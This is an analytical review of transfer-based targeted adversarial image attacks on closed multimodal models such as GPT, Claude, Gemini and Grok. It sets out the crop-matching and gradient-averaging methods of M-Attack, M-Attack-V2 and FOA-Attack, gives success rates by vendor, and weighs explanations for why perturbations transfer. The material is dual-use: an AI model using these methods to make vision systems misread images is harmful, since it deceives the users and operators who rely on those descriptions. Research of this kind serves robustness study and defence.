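# Semantic structure in adversarial perturbations that transfer to closed multimodal models

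## The attacks and the question they raise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model misread it. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made one for a photograph of a sea turtle, changing no pixel value by more than 30 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When they uploaded the altered photo to GPT-4 and asked what was in it, GPT-4 described a firing cannon on a stone base. They had computed the change without access to GPT-4's internals, in about a minute on one graphics processor, using OpenCLIP, a family of image models that anyone can download.

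Keeping the change small is meant to ensure that people still see a turtle. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not test this with viewers, and their limit of 30 is nearly twice what most attacks of this kind have used since. At 20, GPT-4 still answered "turtle". Later attacks have worked on newer models under the tighter limit most attacks now use. The altered images in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) look similar to the originals, but commercial models asked to describe them describe a different picture.

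A perturbation is an array of pixel values, so one can view it as an image by subtracting the original photo from the altered one and magnifying the difference. Classic perturbations look something like television static, but many newer ones show shapes and details of the object that the attacker wanted the model to report. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) even presents it as an advantage of its method that the perturbations capture the characteristics of the target images better than those of rival methods.

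Researchers have long taken adversarial images as evidence that neural networks lack humanlike concepts. They argue that a network that recognised turtles by shell and flippers would not change its answer over a difference that people barely notice. That evidence is weaker than it seemed if a perturbation fools a model by adding a faint cannon to the image. But if the faint cannon is only a by-product, the argument still holds and also applies to today's commercial models.

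### The parts of an attack

The attacker starts with a source image, which they alter, and a target image, whose content the model should report instead. (In the turtle case, a caption, "a cannon", replaced the target image.) The victim is a closed model, meaning a commercial model whose weights and training data are undisclosed. An attacker can only send it pictures through its interface and read its answers.

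A model that answers questions about pictures first uses an encoder to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, so the embeddings of two cannon photos are close together even if hardly any of their pixels match. The language part of the model then works from the encoder's output. An attacker who moves the embedding of a turtle photo close to those of cannon photos has therefore done most of what is needed to make the model answer as if the photo showed a cannon.

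The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two lists, not their magnitudes. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and score 0. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

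Many of the open encoders in these attacks belong to the CLIP family. CLIP has one half for images and one for text, trained together to give a photo and its caption embeddings with a high cosine similarity. Fort and Lakshminarayanan could therefore target the words "a cannon" without having a picture of one, by altering a photo to bring its embedding closer to that of the words.

Nobody outside the company can compute how a closed model's own encoder would respond to a changed pixel. The attacker therefore uses a surrogate, an open encoder on which to compute the perturbation in place of the closed model, and often an ensemble, which is several surrogates attacked at once. Write $x$ for the source image, $t$ for the target image, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $f$ for the surrogate. The attack then looks for

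$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(t)\big) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this formula, as do several of the attacks it compares. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from changing the input to $f$. Crop matching, for instance, requires random crops of the altered image, as well as the whole image, to match the target's embedding.

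A perturbation transfers when it misleads a model that was not used to compute it. The formula does not include the closed model, so if the finished image misleads that model, the perturbation has transferred.

All this describes a targeted attack, which aims at a particular wrong answer. An untargeted attack only needs the answer to be wrong. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, includes an early untargeted attack on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The attackers pushed the altered image's embedding away from the original's without steering it toward a particular target.

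Untargeted and targeted attacks provide very different evidence about features. If an untargeted attack makes a model label a turtle as a rock, it may just have disrupted the model's recognition of the turtle. But if a targeted attack makes a closed model name a cannon, the model did so without ever receiving the target. The perturbation therefore has to contain something that both the surrogate and the closed model treat as a sign of a cannon, and the dispute is about what that is.

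Two scores measure how well a targeted attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of altered images whose descriptions a language model judges similar enough to the target image's description. The keyword matching rate (KMR) is the share whose descriptions contain at least a set fraction of the target's keywords. That fraction is 0.25 for KMR-a, 0.5 for KMR-b and 1 for KMR-c. If the keywords were "cannon", "wheel", "stone" and "smoke", a description would need one of them for KMR-a, two for KMR-b and all four for KMR-c. The stricter versions help distinguish a model that has picked up the target's general subject from one that has picked up its details.

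### What a budget of 16 allows

The $\varepsilon$ in the formula is the perturbation budget, the most any pixel value may change on the scale of 0 to 255. The usual setting is 16, or about 6% of the range, which papers also write as 16/255. At that setting, a mid-grey value of 128 may end up anywhere between 112 and 144.

This cap applies to each value separately and doesn't limit how many values change. Attackers exploit this. In the main tests of Zhao and colleagues, the average change works out at roughly 10 of the 16 permitted steps. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel, and each can shift by any whole number from −16 to +16, so the number of possible perturbations has more than 228,000 digits.

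A perturbation with 33 levels can contain a complete picture in very low contrast. Multiplying it by 8 and adding mid-grey stretches those levels across the whole range from black to white. This is roughly what "magnified" means for a published perturbation, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan shift and rescale the layers of their perturbations in a similar way to make them recognisable. A shape that is obvious after this treatment may be very hard to pick out in the altered photo, where it has an eighth of the contrast and is mixed with the image of a turtle.

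Whether people notice the changes to such an image depends on what they are asked. Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 images, half of them altered, and told them to label each one as perturbed or clean. At a perturbation budget of 16, the usual setting, participants flagged 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At a budget of 8, they flagged about 27% of the altered images and 7% of the clean ones. Attack papers often call these perturbations "imperceptible", but that is too strong, since people who are looking for them notice many of them at the usual setting.

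But the participants were judging whether an image had been tampered with, not what it showed, and people can notice that a turtle's shell looks slightly grainy and still recognize a turtle. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists’ attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* gives the same impression of a case in which Bard mistook a giant panda's face for a woman, with doctored images that looked almost identical to the originals. The puzzle arises even if the image is "unchanged" only in the weaker sense that people still name the source object while the model names the target.

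### Three readings of the visible details

The most natural explanation is that the perturbations transfer because they contain humanlike features, which are patterns that people also use to recognise the object, such as the shape of an ear or a wheel. The open encoders, the closed models and people have all learned that a cannon has a long barrel and wheels. On this explanation, the perturbation adds a faint barrel and wheels, and every model that has learned those shapes responds to them. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which presents the crop-matching attack M-Attack, similarly attributes the attack's success to semantics that vision-language models share, which transfer more readily to unknown models.

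If that is right, the visible shapes cause the transfer. Erasing them should stop it, and keeping only them should preserve most of it. Perturbations in which people can clearly make out the target should transfer better than murky ones, and it shouldn't matter much which surrogate the barrel came from. Models presumably respond to much fainter shapes than people do, which would explain why people looking at the altered photo see only a turtle. In that case, people should start to report the cannon as well once the same perturbation is strong enough.

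Alternatively, the models may share features that people do not use. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label in real data but can be reversed by a change too small to matter to people. Hypothetically, photographs of cannons might tend to have a certain fine grain where light falls on old iron. Encoders trained on similar photographs would all learn the grain because it helps predict the label, and a perturbation that contained it would mislead them all. The perturbation could still contain a visible wheel, because the optimisation strengthens everything that raises the similarity to the target, but the wheel would not be what changes the closed model's output.

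On this account, removing the recognisable shapes from a perturbation should barely reduce transfer. One could also find perturbations that look like noise and transfer just as well, whereas a bare outline of the cannon at the same faint contrast should fail. Transfer should be strong when the surrogate and the closed model have similar designs and learned from similar data. If they differ, it should be weak even when the perturbation contains a clear picture.

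Both accounts assume that the models have features in common, which is not obvious. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, compare the attention maps of ten vision encoders for the same image, and the maps concentrate on different regions. An attention map shows which regions weigh most in an encoder's output, but not which pattern the encoder responds to there, so two encoders could draw on different parts of a cannon and still both represent it as a cannon. The differences are still a reason to be cautious about assuming that models that give the same wrong answer all reached it through the same feature.

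The picture-like look may also come from the attack's own constraints, which favour some of the perturbations the budget allows over others. Many attacks randomly shift or crop the image or add noise at each step, so a pattern is useful only if it works in many positions. Multi-resolution attacks build the perturbation as a sum of coarse and fine layers and optimise them together, which favours large, smooth shapes. With one encoder family and one caption, Fort and Lakshminarayanan get anything from apparent noise to a recognisable scene, depending on which of these constraints they use. A perturbation that looks like a cannon might therefore be little evidence of what the models use to interpret an ordinary photograph.

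The prediction is primarily about the perturbation's appearance. If the constraints change while the surrogate and target stay fixed, the appearance should change too. Without constraints, the perturbation should look like noise even when the attack fully succeeds on the surrogate. Transfer is a separate question, because a constraint could improve appearance, transfer, or both.

The constraints and the surrogate's humanlike features could both contribute to the semantic structure. The formula uses only the target's embedding, so it does not copy pixels from the target into the source, and in the turtle case there was no target image. If a barrel appears in the perturbation, it appears because the surrogate responds to barrels. The surrogate must then have perceptually aligned gradients, at least under these constraints, meaning that changing an image to raise the model's score for a class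 makes it look like that class to people. The constraints would filter out patterns that depend on exact pixel positions and leave the humanlike ones, which the encoder had already learned. It would remain unclear how much the model relies on those humanlike patterns when it processes an unaltered photograph.

The filter is just as compatible with non-robust features. The constraints could produce the visible cannon while a finer pattern that also survives shifting and cropping causes the closed model's answer. The magnified perturbation would look the same either way. Distinguishing the two explanations requires experiments that remove or isolate the visible part and then check what the closed model answers.

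## How the perturbations are computed

The attacks differ mainly in what they compare with the target at each step, which affects what patterns can build up in the perturbation. AttackVLM makes the simplest comparison. Zhao, Pang and colleagues introduced it in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They picked a random caption from a collection of captioned photos and generated a target image from it with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They then altered an unrelated photo until an open encoder gave the two images similar embeddings. Their objective is essentially the earlier formula, with one surrogate and a whole image on each side.

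The attacker uses the encoder's gradient, which shows how quickly the similarity would rise if each pixel value increased. At each step, the attacker moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the similarity, returns any value changed by more than the budget to the nearest permitted value, and computes the gradient again for the new image. AttackVLM repeats this 100 times with a budget of 8, half of what is usual today.

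Zhao, Pang and colleagues also tried matching the caption directly, without a target image. On one CLIP encoder, unrelated photos had an average similarity of 0.14 to the caption, and pictures generated from the caption had 0.31. Altering the photos to match the generated pictures raised their similarity to 0.30. Altering them to match the caption raised it to 0.57, far above the generated pictures, but these images transferred worse to other open models. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models don't share. A high similarity on the surrogate is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation contains the target's features.

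They also looked for those features. They took perturbations that had misled an open model, magnified them tenfold, and found nothing in them related to the target. A captioning model's captions for the perturbations didn't mention the target either. So matching embeddings does not automatically produce the shapes seen in newer perturbations.

(AttackVLM also has an optional second stage, in which the attacker queries the victim repeatedly and uses the answers to improve the perturbation. Success after that stage says much less about shared features, because the attacker has partly fitted the perturbation to the victim itself. The attacks below rely on transfer.)

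### Two ways to reduce overfitting

*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses SSA-CWA, a method that attacks several surrogates at once and combines two earlier techniques. One of these, the spectrum simulation attack (SSA), randomly strengthens or weakens the coarse and fine variations in the image before computing each gradient. This has a similar effect to attacking many slightly different models.

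The second technique, the common weakness attack (CWA), comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. They consider each model's loss, a number that falls as the attack on that model gets better. Let $x'$ be the altered image and $p_i$ the nearest image at which the loss of model $i$ reaches a low point. How much worse the attack does at $x'$ than at $p_i$ depends on the distance between them and on how sharply the loss curves around $p_i$, which a matrix $H_i$ describes. If distance and curvature are uncorrelated across models, then

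$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x'-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x'-p_i)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x'-p_i\|_2^2\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over models and $\|H_i\|_F$ is the overall size of the curvature matrix. The right-hand side is small when $x'$ lies in a flat region and close to every model's low point. To find flat regions, CWA first takes a small step that makes the attack worse, and then computes the gradient from there. To stay close to all the low points, it updates the image with one surrogate after another, which favours directions that help on all of them. Neither condition concerns the perturbation's appearance.

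*MirrorCheck* (2024), a paper on defences, describes the SSA-CWA attack on Bard as untargeted. Later papers compare their own attacks with a targeted version of SSA-CWA.

In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder network that turns the target image's embedding into a perturbation in a single pass, which avoids optimising each image separately. They trained it on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. During training, they added each perturbation to several unrelated pictures and adjusted the decoder so that a CLIP encoder would give the results embeddings close to the target's and far from those of other images. They then fine-tuned the decoder on a smaller dataset, with additional encoders to improve transfer.

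The decoder never receives the source image, so its perturbation has to work on almost any photo. It receives the target only as an embedding of 512 numbers, so, like the other attacks, it can't copy the target's pixels.

### M-Attack, step by step

M-Attack returns to optimising each image separately, but compares random parts of the images instead of the whole. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues describe a loop that runs 300 times in their main tests:

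1. The attacker cuts a random rectangle out of the altered image, covering between half and all of its area, and does the same with the target image.
2. Both crops are then enlarged views of their images, because the attacker resizes them to the encoder's full input size.
3. Each surrogate turns the two crops into embeddings, and the attacker computes their cosine similarity.
4. The attacker averages this similarity over the ensemble, which consists of three CLIP encoders.
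5. Every pixel value inside the source crop moves by one small step, up or down, depending on which direction raises the average.
6. Any value that has left the budget moves back to its limit.

With $x$, $t$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ again standing for the source image, target image, perturbation and budget, the objective is

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\Big(f_j\big(C_s(x+\delta)\big),\; f_j\big(C_t(t)\big)\Big) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

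Here $m$ is the number of surrogates and $f_j$ is the $j$-th surrogate, so dividing the sum by $m$ gives the average over the ensemble. $C_s$ crops and resizes the altered source image, and $C_t$ does the same to the target image. Both change at every step, so over 300 steps the attack approximately maximises the objective averaged over all pairs of crops.

The last two steps of the loop amount to

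$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big)$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $\alpha$ is the step size and "clip" keeps each value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient and discards its size. With a step size of 1, a pixel value that matters enormously to the similarity and one that hardly matters both move by 1. A value that has already reached +16 stays there if the next step would push it further up.

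Li, Zhao and colleagues call this local matching, although even the smallest crops contain half the picture. The cropping mostly varies the position and size at which the surrogates receive each part of the perturbation, so only patterns that work at many positions and sizes get reinforced. For example, a square crop of half the area magnifies its contents by a factor of 1.4, and on an image 224 pixels wide its left edge can lie anywhere in the first 66 pixels.

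Li, Zhao and colleagues found that matching whole images produces the highest similarity on the surrogates but the worst transfer. They conclude that cropping prevents the perturbation from overfitting, which is similar to Zhao, Pang and colleagues' explanation of why caption matching fails. Li, Zhao and colleagues also make the stronger claim that M-Attack works by putting semantic detail into the perturbation and concentrating it where it matters.

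### Why the changes gather at the centre

Li, Zhao and colleagues say that M-Attack concentrates its changes on "semantically rich areas", especially in the centre of the image. But random cropping would favour the centre regardless of the image's content, as the following calculation (not from their paper) shows.

If an image has sides of length 1, a square crop of half its area has sides of length $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, so the crop's left edge can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.29. The crop therefore always contains a central square with sides of about 0.41, which covers about 17% of the image.

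Now take a point near a corner, 10% in from the left edge and 10% in from the top. The crop contains it only if its left edge is at 0.10 or less, which happens in 0.10/0.29, or 34%, of cases. The same has to be true of the top edge, so the chance that the crop contains the point is

$$\left(\frac{0.10}{0.29}\right)^2 \approx 0.12$$

The attack only changes pixels inside the crop. With crops of this size, the centre would get all 300 updates, while the point near the corner would get about 36. These counts would be the same whatever the image shows.

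M-Attack's crops range from half the image's area to all of it, so half-area crops are the extreme case. If the crops are square and all areas are equally likely, about 60% of them contain the point near the corner. The effect is then weaker but still favours the centre, and it strengthens again very close to the edges.

The sign function makes the semantic explanation harder to defend. M-Attack discards the size of the gradient, so every value within a crop takes a step of the same length, even if the important parts of the picture have larger gradients. A semantically important region could still change more overall if successive steps there pointed in the same direction more often than elsewhere, but an accumulation of changes at the centre doesn't show that this happens.

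Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so in most photos both explanations predict changes in the same place. Source images with the main object in a corner could help distinguish them. Changes that followed the object would support the claim about semantically rich areas, while the crop geometry would be enough to explain changes that stayed in the middle.

Li, Zhao and colleagues' diagnosis of the older attacks has a related problem, because it doesn't account for how the values in a perturbation are arranged. They found that the values in failed perturbations closely matched a uniform distribution, in which every permitted value is equally common, and took this as a sign that the perturbations lack semantic structure. But a distribution contains no information about arrangement, so shuffling the pixels of a photo, for example, destroys the picture without changing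 the distribution.

M-Attack's perturbations may well be close to uniform too. The averages that Li, Zhao and colleagues report imply that the mean size of a change is 7.7 and the root mean square is 9.2, compared with 8.2 and 9.5 if all whole numbers from −16 to 16 were equally common. Two averages can't establish the shape of a distribution, but these give no reason to think that M-Attack differs from its predecessors in this respect.

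Moving each value up or down at random 300 times, without letting it go past the budget, would also produce a roughly uniform distribution. This suggests that many of M-Attack's steps cancel each other out, and a later study of its gradients found direct evidence of this.

### Overlapping crops with almost orthogonal gradients

Zhao, Li and colleagues, most of whom had worked on M-Attack, introduced M-Attack-V2 in 2026 after examining the original's gradients. Two successive crops usually share much of the picture. Their gradients in the shared region were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of almost zero, although one would expect similar gradients for the same pixels. As a result, the second step did almost nothing to continue the first.

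Part of this comes from the target, which M-Attack also crops at random. To isolate the effect of the source crops, Zhao, Li and colleagues kept the target crop fixed and drew pairs of source crops with different amounts of overlap, measured as the area the two crops share divided by the area they cover together. Once this ratio fell below 0.8, the gradient similarity was already under 0.1. On an image 224 pixels wide, moving a square crop covering half the image sideways by 18 pixels is enough to lower the ratio to 0.8.

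They attribute this to the way vision transformers process images. A vision transformer, the type of network used in all of M-Attack's surrogates, first cuts its input into a fixed grid of square patches, each 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide depending on the encoder. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and all later processing uses these tokens.

The grid stays in place when the crop moves. Suppose a wheel fits into one 16-pixel patch. If the crop shifts by 8 pixels, half of the wheel falls into the neighbouring patch, and both patches then contain both wheel and background. The same happens across the whole image, so nearly every token changes. The transformer also combines information from different patches through attention, so a change in one token alters the gradients of the others.

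The gradients in vision transformers make the problem worse because they are spiky, with a few very large entries among many small ones. If two patterns of spikes are offset by a few pixels, the large entries in one line up with small entries in the other, so their cosine similarity can be near zero even though they look alike.

Zhao, Li and colleagues looked at ResNet-50, a convolutional network, for comparison. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across the whole image instead of cutting it into separate patches. ResNet-50's gradient pattern stayed consistent when the crops overlapped heavily. This supports the explanation, although the two kinds of network differ in more than the patch grid.

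Successive gradients are nearly orthogonal, but they still share a component that is very small compared with the rest. Two random directions in 150,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003 in magnitude, so even 0.05 would be far above chance. The true chance level is somewhat higher for real gradients because neighbouring pixels are correlated. M-Attack could hardly work if successive gradients had nothing in common.

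### Keeping what the crops share

M-Attack-V2 enlarges the shared part by computing the gradient for several source crops, ten in the main tests, and averaging before it changes the image. Zhao, Li and colleagues write the gradient for crop $k$ as

$$g_k = \mu + \xi_k$$

where $\mu$ is the part common to all crops and $\xi_k$ is the part specific to crop $k$. The common part is defined as the average gradient over all possible crops. When one averages $K$ gradients, $\mu$ stays the same, while the crop-specific parts point in different directions and partly cancel.

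How much they cancel depends on how strongly they are correlated. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared length of the crop-specific part, and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the crop-specific parts of two different crops. The paper gives the bound

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\right) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The left-hand side is the average squared distance between the averaged gradient and $\mu$. With ten crops and no correlation, the right-hand side is $0.1\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.1, it is $0.19\sigma^2$, and adding more crops cannot bring it below $0.1\sigma^2$.

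The second term describes noise that different crops have in common. Zhao, Li and colleagues interpret it as the direction that the crops share and that averaging preserves, but that can't be quite right, because the shared direction is $\mu$, which the variance leaves out. If the crops are independent, as random crops normally are, the second term is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2/K$. The argument for averaging is therefore somewhat stronger than the bound suggests.

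The same model gives an estimate of how small the common part is. In M-Attack-V2, the similarity between the gradients of successive steps rises from almost zero to about 0.2. If this rise comes entirely from averaging ten independent crops, the common part makes up a fifth of the averaged gradient's squared length, and the crop-specific part makes up four fifths. Averaging divides the crop-specific part's squared length by ten, so in a single-crop gradient it would be 40 times that of the common part. Two single-crop gradients would then have a similarity of 1/41, or about 0.02, which fits the "almost zero" of the original M-Attack. The estimate is rough because M-Attack-V2 changes other things too, but it suggests that over 95% of the squared length of M-Attack's gradient at each step is specific to one crop.

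Averaging therefore strengthens the filter described earlier. The filter removes patterns that depend on exact position, but it can let through both humanlike and non-robust features. A fine texture that covers the whole image might pass more easily than a wheel, since every crop contains some of the texture.

In M-Attack-V2, Zhao, Li and colleagues crop the target image only slightly, keeping at least 90% of it. They do this because a new target crop changes the goal of the attack, whereas a new source crop only changes which part of the altered image gets the update. If a crop of a cannon photo cuts off the barrel and leaves mostly grass, that step makes the source image more like grass. To retain some variety, they also retrieve two auxiliary images with embeddings similar to the target's from a large photo collection. The altered image has to match the original target and, with a lower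 weight, the auxiliary images.

They support this with a bound on how far the goal can drift from the target's embedding. Let $L$ be the most that an encoder can magnify a change in its input, and $a$ the average pixel change that heavy cropping causes. The drift from heavy cropping is at most $La$. For an auxiliary image with a milder crop, the drift is at most $La' + d$, where $a'$ is the smaller pixel change and $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of the auxiliary image and the target. The second bound is smaller only if the auxiliary images are close enough to the target. Even then, a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller drift, so the case for auxiliary targets depends on experiments.

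Auxiliary images probably also affect what the perturbation contains. A single photo of a cannon has a particular background, light and camera angle, which all influence its embedding. Three photos of cannons are more likely to have the cannon in common than the background. The perturbation should then contain more of what the encoder associates with cannons in general, whether or not people would recognise it.

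M-Attack-V2 makes two smaller changes for the same purpose as averaging. It keeps a running average of earlier gradients, so directions that recur over many steps build up, and it scales down the spikes so they don't dominate the update. It also uses four CLIP encoders with three different patch sizes, so a pattern that depends on one patch grid is less likely to work on all of them.

### Matching parts instead of summaries

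The attacks above match a single list of numbers that summarises the whole image or crop. FOA-Attack, which Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, also matches the lists that a vision transformer produces for each patch, which contain more detail about individual parts of the picture. It groups the patch lists of each image into three clusters, or five if the first attempt fails, and represents each cluster by its average. It then uses optimal transport to pair the clusters of the altered image with those of the target so that the total difference between their features is as small as possible. The pairing ignores where the clusters are in the image, so a match for the cannon's barrel doesn't have to lie where the barrel was. This part of the objective has a fifth of the weight of the usual whole-image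 comparison. During the optimisation, FOA-Attack also gives more weight to surrogate encoders whose loss falls more slowly than the others', which keeps the perturbation from specialising in the encoders that are easiest to fool. Jia and colleagues describe the resulting perturbations as more structured and closer in meaning to the target than those of earlier attacks. The objective rewards a match with several parts of the target, so one would expect more of its details to appear, but these parts are clusters in an encoder's features and needn't correspond to anything that people would call a barrel or a wheel.

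## Tests on commercial models

Most researchers now test whether a perturbation transfers by following the procedure in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Li, Zhao and colleagues took 100 photos from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, paired each with a target image, and computed one altered image per pair. They asked the closed model to describe the altered image and, separately, the target image. A judge model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pairs that scored above 0.3.

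A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. The judge's instructions assign scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but are "not highly similar", and higher scores to descriptions of the same subject. They also tell the judge to ignore fine details and to tolerate extra information that doesn't contradict the other description. An answer that mentioned both a turtle and a cannon could therefore pass.

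The choice of threshold matters most for weaker attacks. On 1,000 pairs, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87% at a threshold of 0.3 to 61% at 0.5. AnyAttack's fell from 42% to 8%, so about four fifths of its successes at 0.3 shared only a general theme with the target. If the target is a photo of a cannon, a description of "some kind of old machinery" is much weaker evidence of shared features than the word "cannon".

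For KMR, people chose keywords for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and a language model also counts words with similar meanings as matches. Like ASR, KMR doesn't require the source object to be missing from the description.

To check the judge, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three annotators read 300 descriptions from three closed models and decide, without knowing the judge's verdicts, whether each one matched the intended target. By majority vote, the annotators agreed with the judge on 93.7% of the descriptions and counted 77.7% of the attacks as successes, compared with the judge's 79.3%. All 300 descriptions came from one strong attack, though, and people might agree less with the judge about an attack with mostly borderline results. Asking for the description in four different ways changed the success rates by at most three percentage points.

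### From GPT-4o to GPT-6

In 2025, M-Attack achieved success rates of 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5, far above earlier methods. SSA-CWA reached 9%, 4% and 5% on the same models, and AttackVLM never exceeded 2%. Cropping, which depends little on the particular victim model, made a method that had almost always failed on GPT-4o succeed almost every time.

Zhao and colleagues repeat the comparison on current models in the October 2026 version of their M-Attack-V2 paper. The table gives success rates at the usual budget of 16, with KMR-c for M-Attack-V2 in the last column.

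| Closed model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2 KMR-c, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | not tested | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% | 47% |
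| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% | 35% |

M-Attack-V2 almost always misleads models from Anthropic, xAI and Google. OpenAI's models are now the hardest to mislead, but the attack still succeeds on them more often than not. Adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family raises its success rate to between 73% and 83% on the three GPT-6 models.

With only 100 pairs, the rates are imprecise. If the true success rate is 60%, the 95% margin of error is

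$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.096$$

or about 10 points in either direction. With 1,000 pairs it is about 3 points.

This margin only covers chance in the selection of pairs, and the rates also vary from run to run. Zhao and colleagues give results for M-Attack-V2's standard setting in their main comparison, in a study of perturbation budgets and in a study of step sizes. The rates are 60%, 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra, and 76%, 58% and 72% on GPT-6 Luna, a spread of 18 points for nominally the same test. Some of this may be because the attack draws its crops at random and the closed models don't always answer the same way. Gaps of about ten points between methods on 100 pairs mean little. The gap between M-Attack's 40% on GPT-6 Astra and 95% on Grok 4.7 is much too large to be this kind of noise.

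M-Attack-V2 still outperforms M-Attack on all five models in the 1,000-pair test, but nine of the ten success rates are lower than on 100 pairs. In 2025, going from 100 to 1,000 pairs also lowered M-Attack's success rate, from 95% to 87% on GPT-4o and from 29% to 19% on Claude 3.5. The usual 100 pairs may be somewhat easy. For current OpenAI models, 52% to 61% is therefore a better estimate of M-Attack-V2's success rate than the 60% to 76% in the main comparison.

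### Rising on Claude, falling on GPT

M-Attack's success rate has changed greatly between model generations, and in opposite directions for different vendors. It reached 98% on GPT-5, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, from a separate research group, measured 96% on the same model. On GPT-6 Astra, it fell to 40%.

M-Attack succeeds more often on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on earlier Claude models, whereas on GPT models it succeeds less often on the newer one. Wizwand's *Black-box Adversarial Attack on Claude thinking 4.0*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, listed its success rate as 8% in February 2026. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a rate of 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate on Claude Sonnet 5.5 is 85%. FOA-Attack follows the same pattern. Its success rate falls from 94% on GPT-5 to 44% on GPT-6 Astra, but rises from 13% on Claude 4 to 87% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

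Zhao and colleagues also changed the judge, from GPT-4o for the earlier models to GPT-6.1 Sol for the current ones, which could distort comparisons over time. But a stricter or more lenient judge should have moved every vendor's rates in the same direction, so the change is unlikely to explain both a fall of 58 points on one model family and a rise of 77 on another.

Attack success rates on OpenAI's models seem to have started falling before GPT-6. Wizwand's *Targeted Adversarial Attack on GPT 5.4* lists M-Attack at 23% in May 2026 with the model's thinking mode on, and a newer method, FRA-Attack, at 46.1%. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduced FRA-Attack and tested it on 1,000 pairs, requiring a similarity above 0.5. The 23% was probably measured at the same stricter threshold,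 but M-Attack had reached 61% on GPT-4o at 0.5.

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed what they changed. They may have replaced their encoders, trained on altered images, or changed how they resize, compress or filter uploads. Some of these changes would affect the success rate without affecting which features the model uses to recognise a cannon.

The fall on GPT is hard to explain if transfer depends on humanlike features. GPT-6 Astra presumably recognises the barrel of a cannon at least as well as GPT-5 did, and M-Attack puts the same kinds of shapes into its perturbations whichever model receives them. OpenAI's models could have become better at disregarding very faint shapes, as people do, but then Claude would have become much worse at this over a similar period, while presumably getting better at describing images in general. That is possible, but it requires a separate explanation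 for each vendor.

Non-robust features explain both changes more easily. They should transfer best between similar models, and replacing a model's encoder could make the model more or less like CLIP. But this explanation would have fit the opposite results just as well. Nobody outside the companies can measure how similar the encoders are, so the only evidence that Claude has become more like CLIP is the transfer that the similarity is supposed to explain.

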